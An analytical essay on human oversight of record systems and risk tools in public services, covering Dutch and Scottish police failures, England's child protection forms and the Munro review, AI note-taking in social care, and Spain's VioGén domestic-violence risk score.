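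The next day, a unit that sorts complaints gave the case priority 3 based on that page. Three CDs with threatening e-mails and recorded calls were still in the internal post. On 2 August van der Giesen wrote to the officer that her ex-partner had reportedly bought a gun. The officer asked how reliable this was, and two days later he noted it in a digital scratchpad, which colleagues see only if they search for it. An investigator first opened the file on the evening of Sunday 9 August. The investigator did not know about the note. He saw that the case was complex and put it aside until Monday, and van der Giesen died that Monday afternoon.

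Access rules made it harder to combine the available information. The officer who took the complaint could search his own regional unit's records and one year of national data. The sorting unit could search further and found that the ex-partner had been in contact with the police 37 times, but it passed on the number without saying what the contacts were about. At the Safety House, where the police and partner agencies discuss such cases, staff saw no serious threat in the report and gave the case no priority. They did not consult their own information system beforehand because they lacked administrative support.

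Commissie Eenhoorn counted seven people or bodies that handled the case. In their 2022 chapter, Terpstra and colleagues write that she had talked to at least seven officers, but several of the seven had only read her file. The correction matters because it shows how little protection a long chain of checks can give. According to the committee, each person assumed that the earlier steps had gone well and concentrated on moving the criminal case forward, and nobody reconsidered whether she was safe.

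The committee complained that procedures dominated police work and left officers ever less room for professional alertness and craft. But it also found that a checklist might have helped. The police had one with ten questions for stalking cases, which the officer had not used. When the committee filled it in from what van der Giesen had told the police, eight answers were "yes", even with the question about weapons marked unknown. The committee recommended using such checklists and considering wider access to police databases. It wanted officers to exercise more judgement, and regarded the checklist as a way to make them consider the danger to the victim.

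The checklist might not have saved her. Politie Zeeland-West-Brabant's *Onderzoeksrapport TweeSteden* (2016), the force's own reconstruction, found that the stalking instructions, which ran to 11 pages with 44 links, were hard to locate on the intranet. More "yes" answers on the checklist indicated more risk, but it did not specify the score at which an officer should act, or how. The committee was unsure whether any intervention would have prevented the killing.

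Terpstra and colleagues treat Waalwijk as their main example of officers who live in an abstract reality and forget the person they should protect. That reading is too harsh on those who met or spoke to the woman in this case. The telephone staff and the reporting officer together gave her more than four hours. The committee praised the telephone staff's intuition, which it attributed to their direct contact with her, and thought the organisation might be underusing it. The telephone staff's sense of urgency did not reach the people who set the priorities, partly because their notes were too brief. Individual judgement also failed, because the reporting officer played down the threat and a community officer who had heard about the case did nothing.

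The committee thought the failure was partly avoidable but that no individual was to blame. The regional broadcaster Omroep Brabant reported that a lawyer for the father of van der Giesen's son then announced that he would hold the police liable. The killer was sentenced to ten years in prison, and the court of appeal raised the sentence to twelve, according to NL Times' *Ex gets 12 years for killing nurse at Waalwijk hospital*.

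In the *Brief van de Minister van Veiligheid en Justitie* (Ministerie van Veiligheid en Justitie, 2016), the minister told parliament that four police teams were testing a new approach, in which responsibility for each case would sit in one place and information would be combined more actively. He added that much would still depend on the individual officer's assessment.

### The crash on the M9

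A month before the killing in Waalwijk, a car left the M9 motorway near Stirling and went down an embankment. A farmer reported it to Police Scotland on 5 July 2015, but nobody sent a patrol. Officers found the car three days later, after another call from the public. The driver, John Yuill, had died soon after the crash. His partner, Lamara Bell, was still alive but died in hospital four days later.

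Terpstra and colleagues write that the police logged the farmer's call but failed to act on it. They see the distance between local officers and centralised control rooms, whose staff lacked local knowledge, as a main factor in this failure. The public and local officers had raised concerns about that lack of knowledge, which can make it hard to direct a patrol to a remote stretch of road.

A fatal accident inquiry later found a different fault, that the officer had not properly logged the call. COPFS, the Scottish prosecution service, describes such inquiries as a way to establish facts rather than apportion blame. The Herald reported that the officer was inadequately trained. According to ITV News' *Police failure led to 'incomprehensable' suffering in M9 crash deaths* (2024), the sheriff found that police had no system for comparing officers' notebook entries with the action taken. Bell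 would probably have survived with prompt treatment, though perhaps with lasting neurological damage.

The M9 crash is therefore a poor example of system knowledge displacing personal knowledge. Local knowledge might have helped a dispatcher find the car, but only if the dispatcher knew about it. A reliable register of open incidents could have exposed the mistake. BBC News' *M9 crash victim's suffering 'almost incomprehensible'* reports that the sheriff blamed an "organisational failure" that let a human error go undetected. A second check on the call would have been a simple form of human oversight.

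A 2015 inspectorate review found severe cuts in control room staff and pressure to resolve calls quickly. It told the force to stop closing control rooms until someone had reviewed the new arrangements. Police Scotland later pleaded guilty to health and safety failings that "materially contributed" to Bell's death. A court fined it £100,000, and her family received more than £1 million in a civil settlement, according to BBC News' *Fatal Accident Inquiry to be held into M9 crash deaths*. By the time the inquiry reported in 2024, the force had changed its procedures, and the sheriff made no recommendations, as Scottish Liberal Democrats' *Rennie writes to Justice Secretary following FAI report on M9 crash* notes.

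### Computers, cuts and centralisation

Much of what officers disliked after 2013 would have happened with any software. Large budget cuts were a main motive for the Scottish reform, and politicians had promised not to reduce the number of operational officers. The force instead saved on police stations, opening hours and civilian staff, so officers took on more office work. It also moved local officers to specialist units without replacing them, and enlarged the beats of those who stayed. A constable with a bigger area and less time to walk around it will know fewer residents. In the Netherlands, one argument for closing rural police stations was that banks had closed their rural branches too.

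Targets also contributed, as Scottish managers placed more emphasis on performance figures. Terpstra and colleagues see this partly as a way to control a large organisation from the centre. Managers decide what to count, although computers make the figures easy to collect. In the Netherlands, debates about the "core tasks" of the police similarly encouraged officers to take a problem seriously only if it was a matter for criminal law. This helps explain why those who handled van der Giesen's complaint concentrated on preparing a prosecution.

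Information systems had a more direct effect on how people report crime. The Dutch police introduced a "multichannel" model that in theory let citizens report online, by telephone or in person, but the police steered most of them online, and station staff turned away many who came without an appointment. Local officers found that they received less information and received it later, and that online reports were often incomplete. Terpstra and colleagues relate this to the shift towards system-level bureaucracy. The move online also removed some of the everyday conversations from which local officers built their knowledge.

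Imagining the same organisation with different software helps separate these causes. The distant chief would still have misread the farmer, and the overstretched Scottish control rooms would still have needed a second check. A telephone line to forensics would have solved the patrol officer's problem without any change to the reporting program. ASAP and Waalwijk are better evidence against codified information systems, because people there made decisions about someone they had never met, using records that left out important facts. Even in those cases, managers had first separated the decision-makers from the people with the relevant knowledge.

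The research does not establish how much each cause contributed. Both countries reorganised their forces, centralised services and expanded their use of computers over roughly the same years, and the Scottish reform came with large cuts. Much of the evidence consists of officers' accounts after the event. Commissie Kuijken (2018), the official Dutch committee that evaluated the law behind the merger, could not reach a final verdict on the law's effects because the national force was still being formed.

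### An ideal type and its critics

Terpstra and colleagues present the abstract police as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified picture that emphasises certain features of reality so that researchers can see them more clearly. In their view, the picture should be judged by whether it helps, and no real police force has to match it completely. They also call their account of the consequences partly hypothetical, since the evaluation studies gave only a first and limited view.

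An ideal type is hard to refute. If officers communicate through a program, this supports the concept, and if they talk in the canteen, a defender can call those conversations a remnant of the older police. The concept is more useful for raising specific questions, such as what a prosecutor at ASAP knows about a suspect beyond what is on the screen, than for explaining every failure in a large police force.

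The claim that officers lose skills also has weak support. Terpstra and colleagues take it largely from general theories of modern society, including the sociologist George Ritzer's "McDonaldisation", in which rules and systems designed for efficiency replace human judgement. They did not measure officers' skills before and after the reforms. Their examples are more convincing as evidence that officers lost standing and practical room to act, because officers who knew something relevant could not easily reach the decision-maker, or could not get that person to take it into account.

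At a conference in Ghent in September 2019, critics accused Terpstra and two colleagues of naivety and nostalgia. The three reply in their 2022 chapter that digital technology has brought enormous benefits, but that its side effects on the police are serious and not inevitable. They want a better balance between systems and human contact. They also distinguish the abstract police, as an organisation, from abstract policing, and say they do not yet know whether the first leads to the second. Officers in a remote and formal organisation may still do very concrete work on the street.

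The criminologist Tom Cockcroft raised a different objection that month in *The Abstract Police and Police Culture* (2019). He found the concept helpful but argued that the changes reach well beyond the police. Doctors and care workers also spend more of their time organising work, meeting budgets and satisfying managers, and governments that value cost control and transparency are wary of autonomy in any profession. If he is right, a police force that replaced its computer systems would still face much of the same pressure. Terpstra and colleagues accept that other organisations have become more abstract too. Their 2019 article described the abstract police as a largely unintended outcome, but *The abstract police*, an essay collection edited by Terpstra, Salet and Fyfe (2022), raises the possibility that it is instead a deliberate response to a more complex society.

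The 2022 chapter also describes a benefit for patrol officers that the earlier article did not discuss. Officers with a mobile device or an on-board computer depend less on the dispatcher, because they can look up information they once had to request from the control room. But each search leaves a trace, and supervisors can more easily find out where officers have been and what they have done.

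## England: a computer record system for child protection social workers

In the 2000s, the government required councils in England to record their work with vulnerable children in the Integrated Children's System (ICS), a set of electronic forms with deadlines. Social workers still decided which children needed help, and the ICS made no predictions about families, unlike the child welfare risk scores that some American counties use. The government later withdrew many of the rules behind the system, so the case gives some idea of whether professional judgement recovers after such rules are removed.

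### Why the government wanted a common record

Victoria Climbié died in London in 2000, aged eight, after months of abuse by her great-aunt and the great-aunt's partner. Social workers, police officers and doctors had all come across her. Lord Laming's public inquiry, which reported in 2003, heavily criticised how social services in the borough of Haringey had handled referrals and assessments. Inquiries into other children's deaths had blamed records that staff had lost, left incomplete or failed to share. White, Broadhurst and colleagues, in *Whither practice-near research in the modernization programme*, trace the government's "modernisation" of children's services to such high-profile inquiries.

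A common electronic record could deal with some of these failures. A social worker taking over a case could read what her predecessor had done, and a manager could check whether anyone had visited.

The questions were also broad for a good reason. *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (Munro, 2011) explains that research in the 1990s had found that professionals concentrated on alleged incidents of abuse and paid too little attention to a child's overall care. Most enquiries ended without further action, although many of the parents had problems such as domestic violence or mental illness and got no help with them. Guidance issued in 2000 therefore told social workers to consider the child's development, the parents' abilities and the family's circumstances together, and the ICS turned this guidance into forms.

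### A family in ten pages

When a teacher, neighbour or police officer reported a concern, the department had one day to decide on a response and log it. If it chose an initial assessment, a social worker had seven days to see the child and complete the assessment. By 2010 this limit was ten working days. Cases that needed further assessment went on to a "core" assessment, which had a limit of 35 working days.

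The initial assessment form usually ran to ten pages. Besides the coded fields, it had more than twenty free-text boxes on subjects such as the child's "self-care skills" and the "family's social integration". Each child in a family needed a separate record. The software locked entries after 24 hours, after which social workers needed special permission to correct them.

Suppose a father loses his job and starts drinking, and his daughter misses school to look after her brother. On the form, the job loss goes under family circumstances, the drinking under parenting and the absences under the daughter's education. Her brother has his own record. A reader can find each fact but has to work out how one led to another.

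### Closing cases on time

*The Chiasmus of Design*, by Wastell, White and Broadhurst, gives the most detailed account of the system in use. From 2007, the researchers studied 15 initial assessment teams in a London borough, an English county, a northern metropolitan borough, a unitary authority and a rural Welsh authority. They spent about 240 days observing and analysing everyday work, ran ten focus groups, conducted 60 formal interviews and read case files, including the records of 65 children in one authority. In *When policy o'erleaps itself*, White, Wastell and colleagues (2010) report from a two-year ethnography that micromanagement through the ICS had disrupted the work.

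The average department in England received about 300 referrals a month. One team leader said she had 50 new contacts in her inbox and had to clear them all by the end of the day. She admitted that this made her more likely to close them, and said her team was looking to close cases rather than open them. In one authority, a traffic-light display showed how much time remained. Managers in another planned to print weekly graphs of how well staff met the targets, with tables of individual failures.

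Teams developed rules of thumb to get through the work. They routinely treated anonymous referrals as malicious and closed cases involving children over 13, reasoning that these children must be resilient by now. One team sent the parents a letter after each of the first two police notifications of domestic violence and visited only after the third. When a grandmother raised concerns about a baby, a team leader closed the case because a health visitor had seen the baby recently and thought things were not as bad as the grandmother claimed.

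Some of these closures were probably right. But in files on open cases, Wastell and colleagues often found repeated initial assessments, each more serious than the last, before the department took the case on. The suspicion of anonymous callers is especially troubling because a family friend who asked to remain anonymous had twice reported concerns about Victoria Climbié. Laming had identified this bias as a source of error in two London boroughs.

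Managers could also reinterpret a requirement to suit the deadline. One told a social worker that the question on the form was only whether the child "has been seen", so she could answer yes if a teacher had seen the child. The social worker thought an assessment was pointless if she had not seen the children herself. Another social worker refused to finish an assessment until a health visitor had called her back. Her manager said the answer would not change the outcome, but she told him she would not put her name to the assessment.

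Social workers therefore kept their formal authority to decide, but in practice they often could not find out enough about a family. They now used much of their discretion to ration visits and meet deadlines.

### Making the form fit the work

Like the Norwegian officers who wrote little in their databases, the social workers found ways around the forms. In all five authorities they used what they called "front and backing", which meant filling in the referral at the front and the outcome at the back but skipping most of the pages in between, which were about the child. Others copied text from one child's record to another, or wrote about "the children" in the plural so that one account would fit them all. Busy teams asked students to complete overdue records for cases the students knew nothing about.

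One workaround gave families more attention. A team would log an assessment as complete to meet the target, but keep the case open for "review" while it gathered more information. This gave the social worker time to reach a better judgement. It also made the official record false, and the practice could last only until inspectors noticed.

Wastell and colleagues found that even filling in the forms perfunctorily left social workers too little time to talk to families. They don't say how many hours were spent at the screen, so the size of this loss is unclear. They also describe their tone as deliberately polemical. Teams with fewer referrals and better resources relied less on risky short cuts to cope, which suggests that the workload caused much of the trouble. The deadlines and targets were government policy and would have put pressure on staff using paper forms too, but the software made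 them harder to ignore.

Social workers' habit of skipping the pages between the front and back also weakens the case for leaving everything to them. Those pages covered the child's wider development, which researchers had found social workers neglecting before the ICS existed.

### Parton's argument about narrative

In *Changes in the form of knowledge in social work*, Parton (2008) gives a broader account of what such forms do. He argues that over about thirty years, as information technology spread, social work moved from a narrative to a database way of thinking. He describes this as a shift from "social" to "informational" knowledge, and asks how far social workers are still mainly concerned with people and their relationships. Community Care, a magazine for social workers, quotes his description of the older approach, in which a social worker tried to give a subjective and social picture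 of the client by telling their whole life story.

A narrative puts events in order and suggests why one led to another. A database stores items separately, so that staff can search, count and compare them without knowing the rest of the story. The 65 records that Wastell and colleagues read closely resembled a database. The information was thin and scattered across many boxes, and a reader could hardly form a whole picture of the child. The researchers even found it hard to tell the social workers' own words from the form's headings and explanatory notes.

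Parton's distinction explains why a complete form can still be a poor account of a family. But the older case notes were not necessarily accurate either. A well-told story can rest on a mistaken first impression and leave out whatever does not fit, whereas an empty box at least shows that a question has not been answered. The Dutch officer who took Linda van der Giesen's complaint wrote a narrative report that omitted the gun.

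### What the Munro review recommended

Opposition to the ICS grew after the trial over the death of "Baby P", a 17-month-old boy who died in Haringey in August 2007. When the trial ended in November 2008, newspapers reported that the system left social workers less time to visit families. The trade union UNISON told an official inquiry that disputes over the system were developing and that staff avoided using it when they could. The government's own pilots had already produced complaints about extra work and bureaucracy. Shaw, Bell and Sinclair (2009) and other researchers called for a review because they considered the system's difficulties inherent rather than temporary.

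In June 2010, the education secretary, Michael Gove, asked Eileen Munro of the London School of Economics to review child protection in England. In her final report, published in May 2011, she concluded that the system had become too bureaucratic and more concerned with compliance than with whether children got help. The main guidance on how agencies should work together was 55 times longer than in 1974.

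Munro did not want to abolish procedures, because she thought they helped people from different agencies predict what the others would do, gave novices a start and served experienced staff as a checklist. But novices can follow a procedure without understanding it, and no manual covers every family. She also described a vicious circle in which prescribing social workers' tasks too heavily lowers their job satisfaction, so more of them fall ill or leave. Those who remain take on more cases and have less time to build relationships with families, so results get worse and satisfaction falls again. Her diagram of this circle shows the direction of each effect but not its size.

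She recommended that the government:

- remove the distinction between initial and core assessments, along with their deadlines;
- stop prescribing national assessment forms and approaches to computer systems;
- keep the rules that different agencies need in order to work together;
- invest in social workers' knowledge and skills, because removing prescription alone would not bring the desired improvement.

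Munro thought recording was vital to child protection, and wanted new computer systems to preserve the family's story. By then the government had dropped the requirement to use the prescribed system, but most councils still had software built to its design. Munro also found that councils created most of the bureaucracy that held practitioners back, so changing national policy could remove only part of it.

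Her review is not wholly independent support for the ethnographers' findings, because Sue White sat on its expert reference group, and White and David Wastell both belonged to its information technology group.

### Whether judgement recovered

In 2011, the government allowed eight local authorities to set aside some of the assessment rules. Emily Munro, who is not related to Eileen, evaluated the trials with Lushey in *The impact of more flexible assessment practices* (Munro and Lushey, 2012). They examined documents from all eight authorities and studied three of them in depth. They read 22 case records and interviewed 33 social workers and managers and seven professionals from other agencies.

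The authorities replaced the two assessments with one and cut down the tick boxes. Social workers could decide what was worth recording, and their accounts of families read better as a narrative. They could arrange visits at times that suited families, and had more time to explore a child's wishes or consult other agencies. Community Care reported that the trials had also led to more family visits. Interviewees disagreed about whether they had more time for direct work overall, because some now had to analyse and write up the extra information they collected.

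The loss of deadlines also did some harm, because simple cases that social workers would once have closed quickly stayed open, and some families waited longer to hear that nothing further would happen. One professional pointed out that having an open case helped a social worker avoid being given another. Six of the eight authorities set their own limit of 35 or 45 working days for the new assessment. Most interviewees welcomed having a limit, but almost all opposed returning to two assessments with rigid statutory deadlines.

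Munro and Lushey rated 13 of the 22 assessments as good. This rating does not cover assessments made under the old rules, so it cannot show an improvement. They also found that, even with more time, social workers did not always engage younger children effectively, some assessments left out fathers and other men, and very few used research or theory. The benefits of flexibility depended on the skill and capacity of individual workers and on the organisation around them.

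Seven of the eight authorities had also worked closely with Eileen Munro's review, so they were probably more committed to reform than most. One of them, the London borough of Hackney, had already reorganised its social workers into small teams, each with a coordinator who entered all the data. An evaluation cited by the review credited the new arrangement with more time for families and a fall in the share of agency staff from 50 to 7 per cent. But Hackney had changed its recruitment, training and supervision as well as cutting procedures, so the improvements cannot be attributed to fewer procedures alone.

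The trials contributed to a national change in April 2013, when new guidance removed the requirement for separate initial and core assessments, according to a follow-up published under the same title in 2014. On this evidence, a government can restore social workers' authority over the form and timing of an assessment within a couple of years. Their practical room to use their judgment returned more unevenly, because the number of cases did not fall when the number of rules did. The trials offer little evidence that social workers' skill recovered, or that the ICS had reduced it.

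### Checking a machine's account of a visit

Councils are now buying tools meant to reduce the time social workers spend writing. According to *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools in social care?* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026), dozens of English authorities are piloting software that records a meeting, transcribes it and summarises it in a standardised template. The Christian charity CARE (2026) gives a figure of 85 local authorities, citing research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of AI.

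CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, reports that the institute's researchers worked in 17 authorities in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025. They interviewed 39 social workers who had used AI, and senior staff who bought or evaluated the tools. Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* says that almost all the social workers reported real benefits. In *Scribe and prejudice* (2026), Imogen Parker of the institute argues that the tools could give social workers considerably more time for the people in their care, but that poorly reviewed output could have serious consequences. CARE reports that errors have included gibberish and false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records.

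A social worker who checks such a draft was at the meeting it describes, an advantage that many overseers of automated systems lack. She cannot find out why the software wrote that a client was suicidal, but she can remember that he said nothing of the kind. Omissions are harder to catch, because a fluent summary may leave out a hesitation or a passing remark about a boyfriend, and she will notice only if she still remembers it when she reads the draft. A colleague who takes over the case has only the text. Writing up a visit can also make a social worker think about what she saw, and she may think less about it if she only corrects a draft.

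The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes findings that social workers accept full responsibility for these documents but disagree widely about how reliable the tools are and what a "human in the loop" should do. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work Magazine, reports that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors. Councils have mostly evaluated the tools for efficiency, not for their effects on people who receive care. If managers assign more cases because the tools save time, social workers will have less time to check each draft.

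Even a careful check of every draft can miss a bias that appears only across many cases. LSE reports that in research led by Sam Rickman, AI summaries of care notes used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women. The summaries more often omitted similar needs in women or described them in milder terms. A social worker reading a mild but accurate sentence about one woman has no reason to change it. To find the pattern, someone would have to compare many summaries from the same model, and it is still unclear which models councils are using.

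## Spain: police officers and the VioGén risk score

Spanish police officers who deal with violence against women get a computer's estimate of the risk, whereas English social workers still had to judge for themselves how much danger a child was in, however many boxes they filled in. When a woman reports her partner or former partner, officers enter facts into a system called VioGén, which estimates the risk of another attack. The result determines how closely the police protect her. Officers may raise it, so they oversee an automated assessment that relies mainly on information they provide.

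The Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007, following a 2004 law on gender violence. Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) contains the current protocol and reports that the police had by then used the system to attend to more than 831,500 women and had made over 7.1 million risk assessments.

### From the interview to police protection

An assessment starts with the woman's account. The ministry's manual for the previous version, *Guía de Procedimiento 2020 VPR5.0-H y VPER4.1* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), tells officers to let her describe events freely and to check her account against other sources, such as witnesses, medical reports and the accused man. Officers should then fill in the form themselves, asking direct questions only where an item requires them. Practice seems to differ. *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*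 (Catanzaro, 2020) describes officers going through the online form with the woman. Women who spoke to researchers for *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), a study by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, remembered answering the form's questions while still in shock, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital.

The 2020 form has 35 indicators, which cover the history of violence, the man, the woman's vulnerability, any children and aggravating circumstances. Some are plain facts, such as whether the man is under 24, but others require officers to use judgement in grading how serious the violence or threats were. Attempted strangulation always counts as very serious, even if the woman needed no treatment. An officer who hesitates between two grades should choose the more serious one.

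The software gives each indicator a weight and adds up the weights of those that are present. Eticas reproduces the thresholds for an earlier version of the form, in which the total could in theory reach about 77:

| Total | Risk level |
|---|---|
| up to 9.353 | not appreciated |
| up to 21.886 | low |
| up to 34.715 | medium |
| up to 45.284 | high |
| above 45.284 | extreme |

On this scale, a woman with a total of 21 was rated low risk, and one more indicator with a weight of 1 would have moved her to medium. The designers derived the weights from a study of 3,907 victims who had reported violence in autumn 2015, giving more weight to indicators more strongly associated with a new attack. Since 2019 the system has included a second calculation, the H-scale, based on signs that a case could end in homicide. It can automatically raise a case from a lower level to medium or high.

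Each risk level requires police measures that take effect immediately. Catanzaro reports that at the lowest levels, officers occasionally check on the woman discreetly. At the highest, the police give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her home. Officers can add other measures if they think these will help.

The assessment also goes to the judge and the prosecutor. In February 2018 in Castellón, Itziar P. gave police officers recordings of her husband saying that they would all end up dead. VioGén rated the risk as low. She asked a judge to stop him from seeing their two daughters, and the judge refused, partly because of that rating. Her husband killed both girls in September.

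Officers later complete a follow-up form, which also covers encouraging signs, such as whether the man has kept his distance or shown remorse. In the 2020 version, officers record how much danger the woman thinks she is in and whether they agree with her. Under the 2025 protocol, they must repeat the assessment within 72 hours at extreme risk, seven days at high risk and 30 days at medium risk. At low risk, they have 60 days if court measures are in force and 90 days if not. If the woman makes a new complaint or the man breaches a court order, they complete the first form again.

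### What officers may change

Published accounts differ on how far officers can depart from the score. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, writes that they can adapt the assessment, and the definitions at the start of the 2025 protocol also refer simply to modifying it. The detailed rules from the Ministerio del Interior are narrower. On both the first form and the follow-up, officers can raise the level but not lower it, and only when they have indications of danger that the form does not capture. The 2020 manual had the same restriction.

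Officers can still affect the result in other ways. Before the case file goes to court, they have up to 72 hours to complete the first form as many times as they need, and only the last version goes into the file. This gives them time to replace "not known" with a proper answer. It also lets an officer who dislikes the result reconsider whether a threat was serious or very serious, which could raise or lower the score without anyone recording an override. The software warns officers about some inconsistent answers, but it cannot check their answers against what the woman said.

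Officers also decide when to end active monitoring. After contacting the woman and reassessing her risk, they can close a low-risk case with no court measures if they judge that the conditions for another attack are absent. At any risk level, they close the case if the man is in prison and cannot reach her. Officers can therefore still reduce protection in some cases, even though they cannot lower a score.

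The ministry limited officers' judgement because, according to Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, professionals need more specialised knowledge the more a risk estimate depends on them. Eticas cites a figure of 27,000 officers involved in monitoring VioGén cases, of whom only 2,000 specialised in gender violence. The one-way rule also prevents an inexperienced officer from lowering a woman's score out of optimism, while raising it needlessly mainly takes up police time.

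### What remains secret

Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has been in charge of VioGén since its early stages, told Catanzaro that it used a "simple algorithm". He declined to disclose the exact formula or how his team had built the H-scale.

The scoring method is only partly secret. The indicators are public, López Ossorio's doctoral thesis gave the older thresholds, and he and colleagues have published a study of the factors behind the H-scale. Eticas acknowledged that the statistical model was available but complained that it could not get the data behind it. Outsiders still lack the exact formula in current use and the records needed to test it.

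In Burrell's terms, the score is opaque through secrecy, since it is a weighted sum that anyone with the formula could follow. The 2025 protocol also rules out machine learning, and the thresholds do not change as new cases come in.

Officers know which facts the form covers, so they can recognise when it omits an important one and raise the score. It is harder for them to adjust the score for a fact the form already includes. An officer who finds a death threat especially convincing cannot see how much it added to the total, and the rule on raising scores refers to indications outside the form.

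The Basque police have used a different tool, the EPV-R, a scale of 20 items. Its designers, led by the psychologist Enrique Echeburúa, published the points for each item and the total at which a case counts as high risk. An officer can therefore recalculate the score by hand and see which answers produced it, though a busy officer may not have time to do so.

### Where the 95 per cent comes from

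Critics of VioGén often say that officers keep the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases. Catanzaro attributes the figure to a 2014 study, which Eticas identifies as a doctoral thesis by J. Zurita Bayona at the Autonomous University of Madrid. Sanz Gallardo credits the finding to Eticas's audit, which only cited it. All three sources therefore rely on one measurement, made before the ministry's major revisions of the form in 2016 and 2019.

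In July 2024 The New York Times reported, citing officials, that the police accepted the scores about 95 per cent of the time. The rate may have stayed the same for ten years, or the officials may have repeated the old figure. Eticas also describes the rate in two ways, as the share of cases in which officers kept the score and as the share of officers who did so. The two shares could be very different if a few officers make most of the changes.

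The rate at which officers keep the system's scores is not enough to support Eticas's conclusion that they are handing over their decisions to it. In each of three imaginary regions with 1,000 assessments, officers raise 50 scores and keep 950.

In the first region, officers study every case and raise the 50 scores they think are too low. In the second, officers would think 200 scores were too low if they studied every case, but they have time to study only 250 cases. They find and raise 50 of the 200, which leaves 150 women with less protection than they would have received if an officer had studied their case. In the third, officers study every case, raise 50 scores and think another 100 are too high. They are not allowed to lower scores, so these 100 disagreements appear in the statistics as acceptance.

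| | Agreement | Deference | Disagreement without power to lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases studied | 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Scores raised | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Scores kept | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Kept, but too low to an officer who studied the case | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Kept, but too high to an officer who studied the case | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The ministry could tell these regions apart by taking a random sample of cases and asking officers to study each one and record their own estimate of the risk before they see the score. In the first region, about 5 per cent of these estimates would be higher than the score. In the second, about 20 per cent would be higher, which is four times the share of scores that officers raise in ordinary work. In the third, a further 10 per cent would be lower. Earlier versions of the form would show whether officers had changed their answers after seeing the result.

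If women whose scores officers had raised went on to suffer more violence than others with the same automatic score, the officers had probably noticed something the form did not capture. But a higher level brings more protection, which may prevent the violence that would have shown the officers were right. Scores known to be wrong allow a clearer test, and a technical fault produced such scores in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

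There is weak evidence that police officers in Spain defer to the VioGén score. Eticas cites an observation from 2020 that officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload. A heavier workload does not make the score more accurate, so if officers overrode it less often for this reason, that would suggest they were checking it less. But Eticas had no data of its own on this, and the mix of cases may also have changed during the pandemic.

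Officers have practical reasons to leave a score alone. If they raise it, they or their colleagues must immediately provide the extra protection. If they keep a low score and the man attacks again, they can point out that the system produced it. Under the 2025 protocol, officers formally make the final decision, but the rules on raising scores don't require them to explain why they kept one. Eticas recommended written reasons whether officers raise a score or keep it. This would make officers more accountable, though it would achieve little if they pasted the same sentence into every file.

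### Polish job counsellors

Polish job centres, which began profiling unemployed people in 2014, had an even lower override rate. A counsellor entered a person's answers to a set of questions, and a computer assigned the person one of three profiles, which determined what kinds of help the job centre could offer. Counsellors could change the profile. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in 0.58 per cent of cases.

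Spanish officers changed scores more than eight times as often as Polish counsellors changed profiles, even though the officers could only raise scores. This makes the Polish figure more striking, but that figure has the same weakness as evidence, because a counsellor who wanted a different profile might have entered an answer differently, and the statistics would then show agreement. Counsellors might also have thought that most profiles were right, or that the choice made little difference to the help available. The rates do not show which group was more careful, because an unemployed person in the wrong profile faces a different danger from a woman whose partner has threatened to kill her.

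Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, because parliament had not set out in law which data the job centres could collect. The government abolished the system the following year.

### Women killed after an assessment

The New York Times also reported in 2024 that at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after VioGén had assessed them. It examined a judicial review of 98 of these homicides and found that the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo, relying on a summary by the Human Rights Research Center, gives the figure as 55 of 247. This mistake treats the 149 women outside the review as if they had all received higher scores. It lowers the share rated at negligible or low risk from 56 to 22 per cent, which makes VioGén look better than the evidence allows.

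Even the correct figure, 55 of 98, is hard to interpret without knowing how many women receive low scores. According to Eticas, 87 per cent of active cases in 2021 were in the two lowest levels. If the scores were unrelated to homicide, about 85 of the 98 women would have been in those levels. So the scores probably gave some indication of who was in most danger, although the comparison is rough because the homicides happened over many years and the 87 per cent is for 2021 only.

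Catanzaro cites an older, less favourable figure from a leaked document from Spain's judicial council. According to the document, 14 of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker had a low or non-specific rating. In 2015, 94 per cent of all active cases were in the two lowest levels, so one would expect about 14 of 15 women chosen at random to be there. Fifteen deaths are too few to establish much, but they give no sign that the version in use at the time could identify the women who would be killed.

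Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised on VioGén from the beginning, argues that critics should judge it by how well it predicts new assaults, because homicides are so rare. López Ossorio puts the chance that a woman will be killed after reporting at about one in 10,000. The designers' study of the H-scale shows how hard such rare events are to predict. The scale flagged 84 per cent of the homicides, but it also wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the other cases. If 100,000 women were assessed at that setting and ten of them would be killed, the scale would flag about eight of the ten, along with roughly 40,000 women who would not be killed.

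The officers had the authority to raise all 55 of the low scores, but most women with low scores are not killed, and the homicide figures do not show how many of the 55 cases contained a warning the officer could have recognised. To judge the officers, investigators would have to compare each form with the interview and the other evidence available that day.

### Officers' prejudices and the limits of the audit

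Supporters of VioGén reply that officers' own judgement can be worse than the formula. The ministry designed the system to standardise assessments across Spain, so that a woman's protection would depend less on the prejudices or experience of the officer she met. Two of the women Eticas interviewed described the kind of treatment this was meant to prevent. One, a migrant, said officers told her that it was all her fault and that she should go back to her country. Police in another city accepted her complaint, and VioGén rated her at high risk. Another woman said an officer called her a liar, so she waited at the station for the next shift and was there for 12 hours.

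These accounts support using a fixed method but also show its limits. The formula could not help the migrant woman until an officer agreed to register her complaint. Even then, an officer who distrusts a woman may record her injuries as minor or mark a threat as absent, and the software will weigh that answer like any other. VioGén can standardize how officers combine facts, but it has less influence on how they establish them. Researchers could measure how much officers still differ by showing many of them the same recorded interview and comparing their completed forms.

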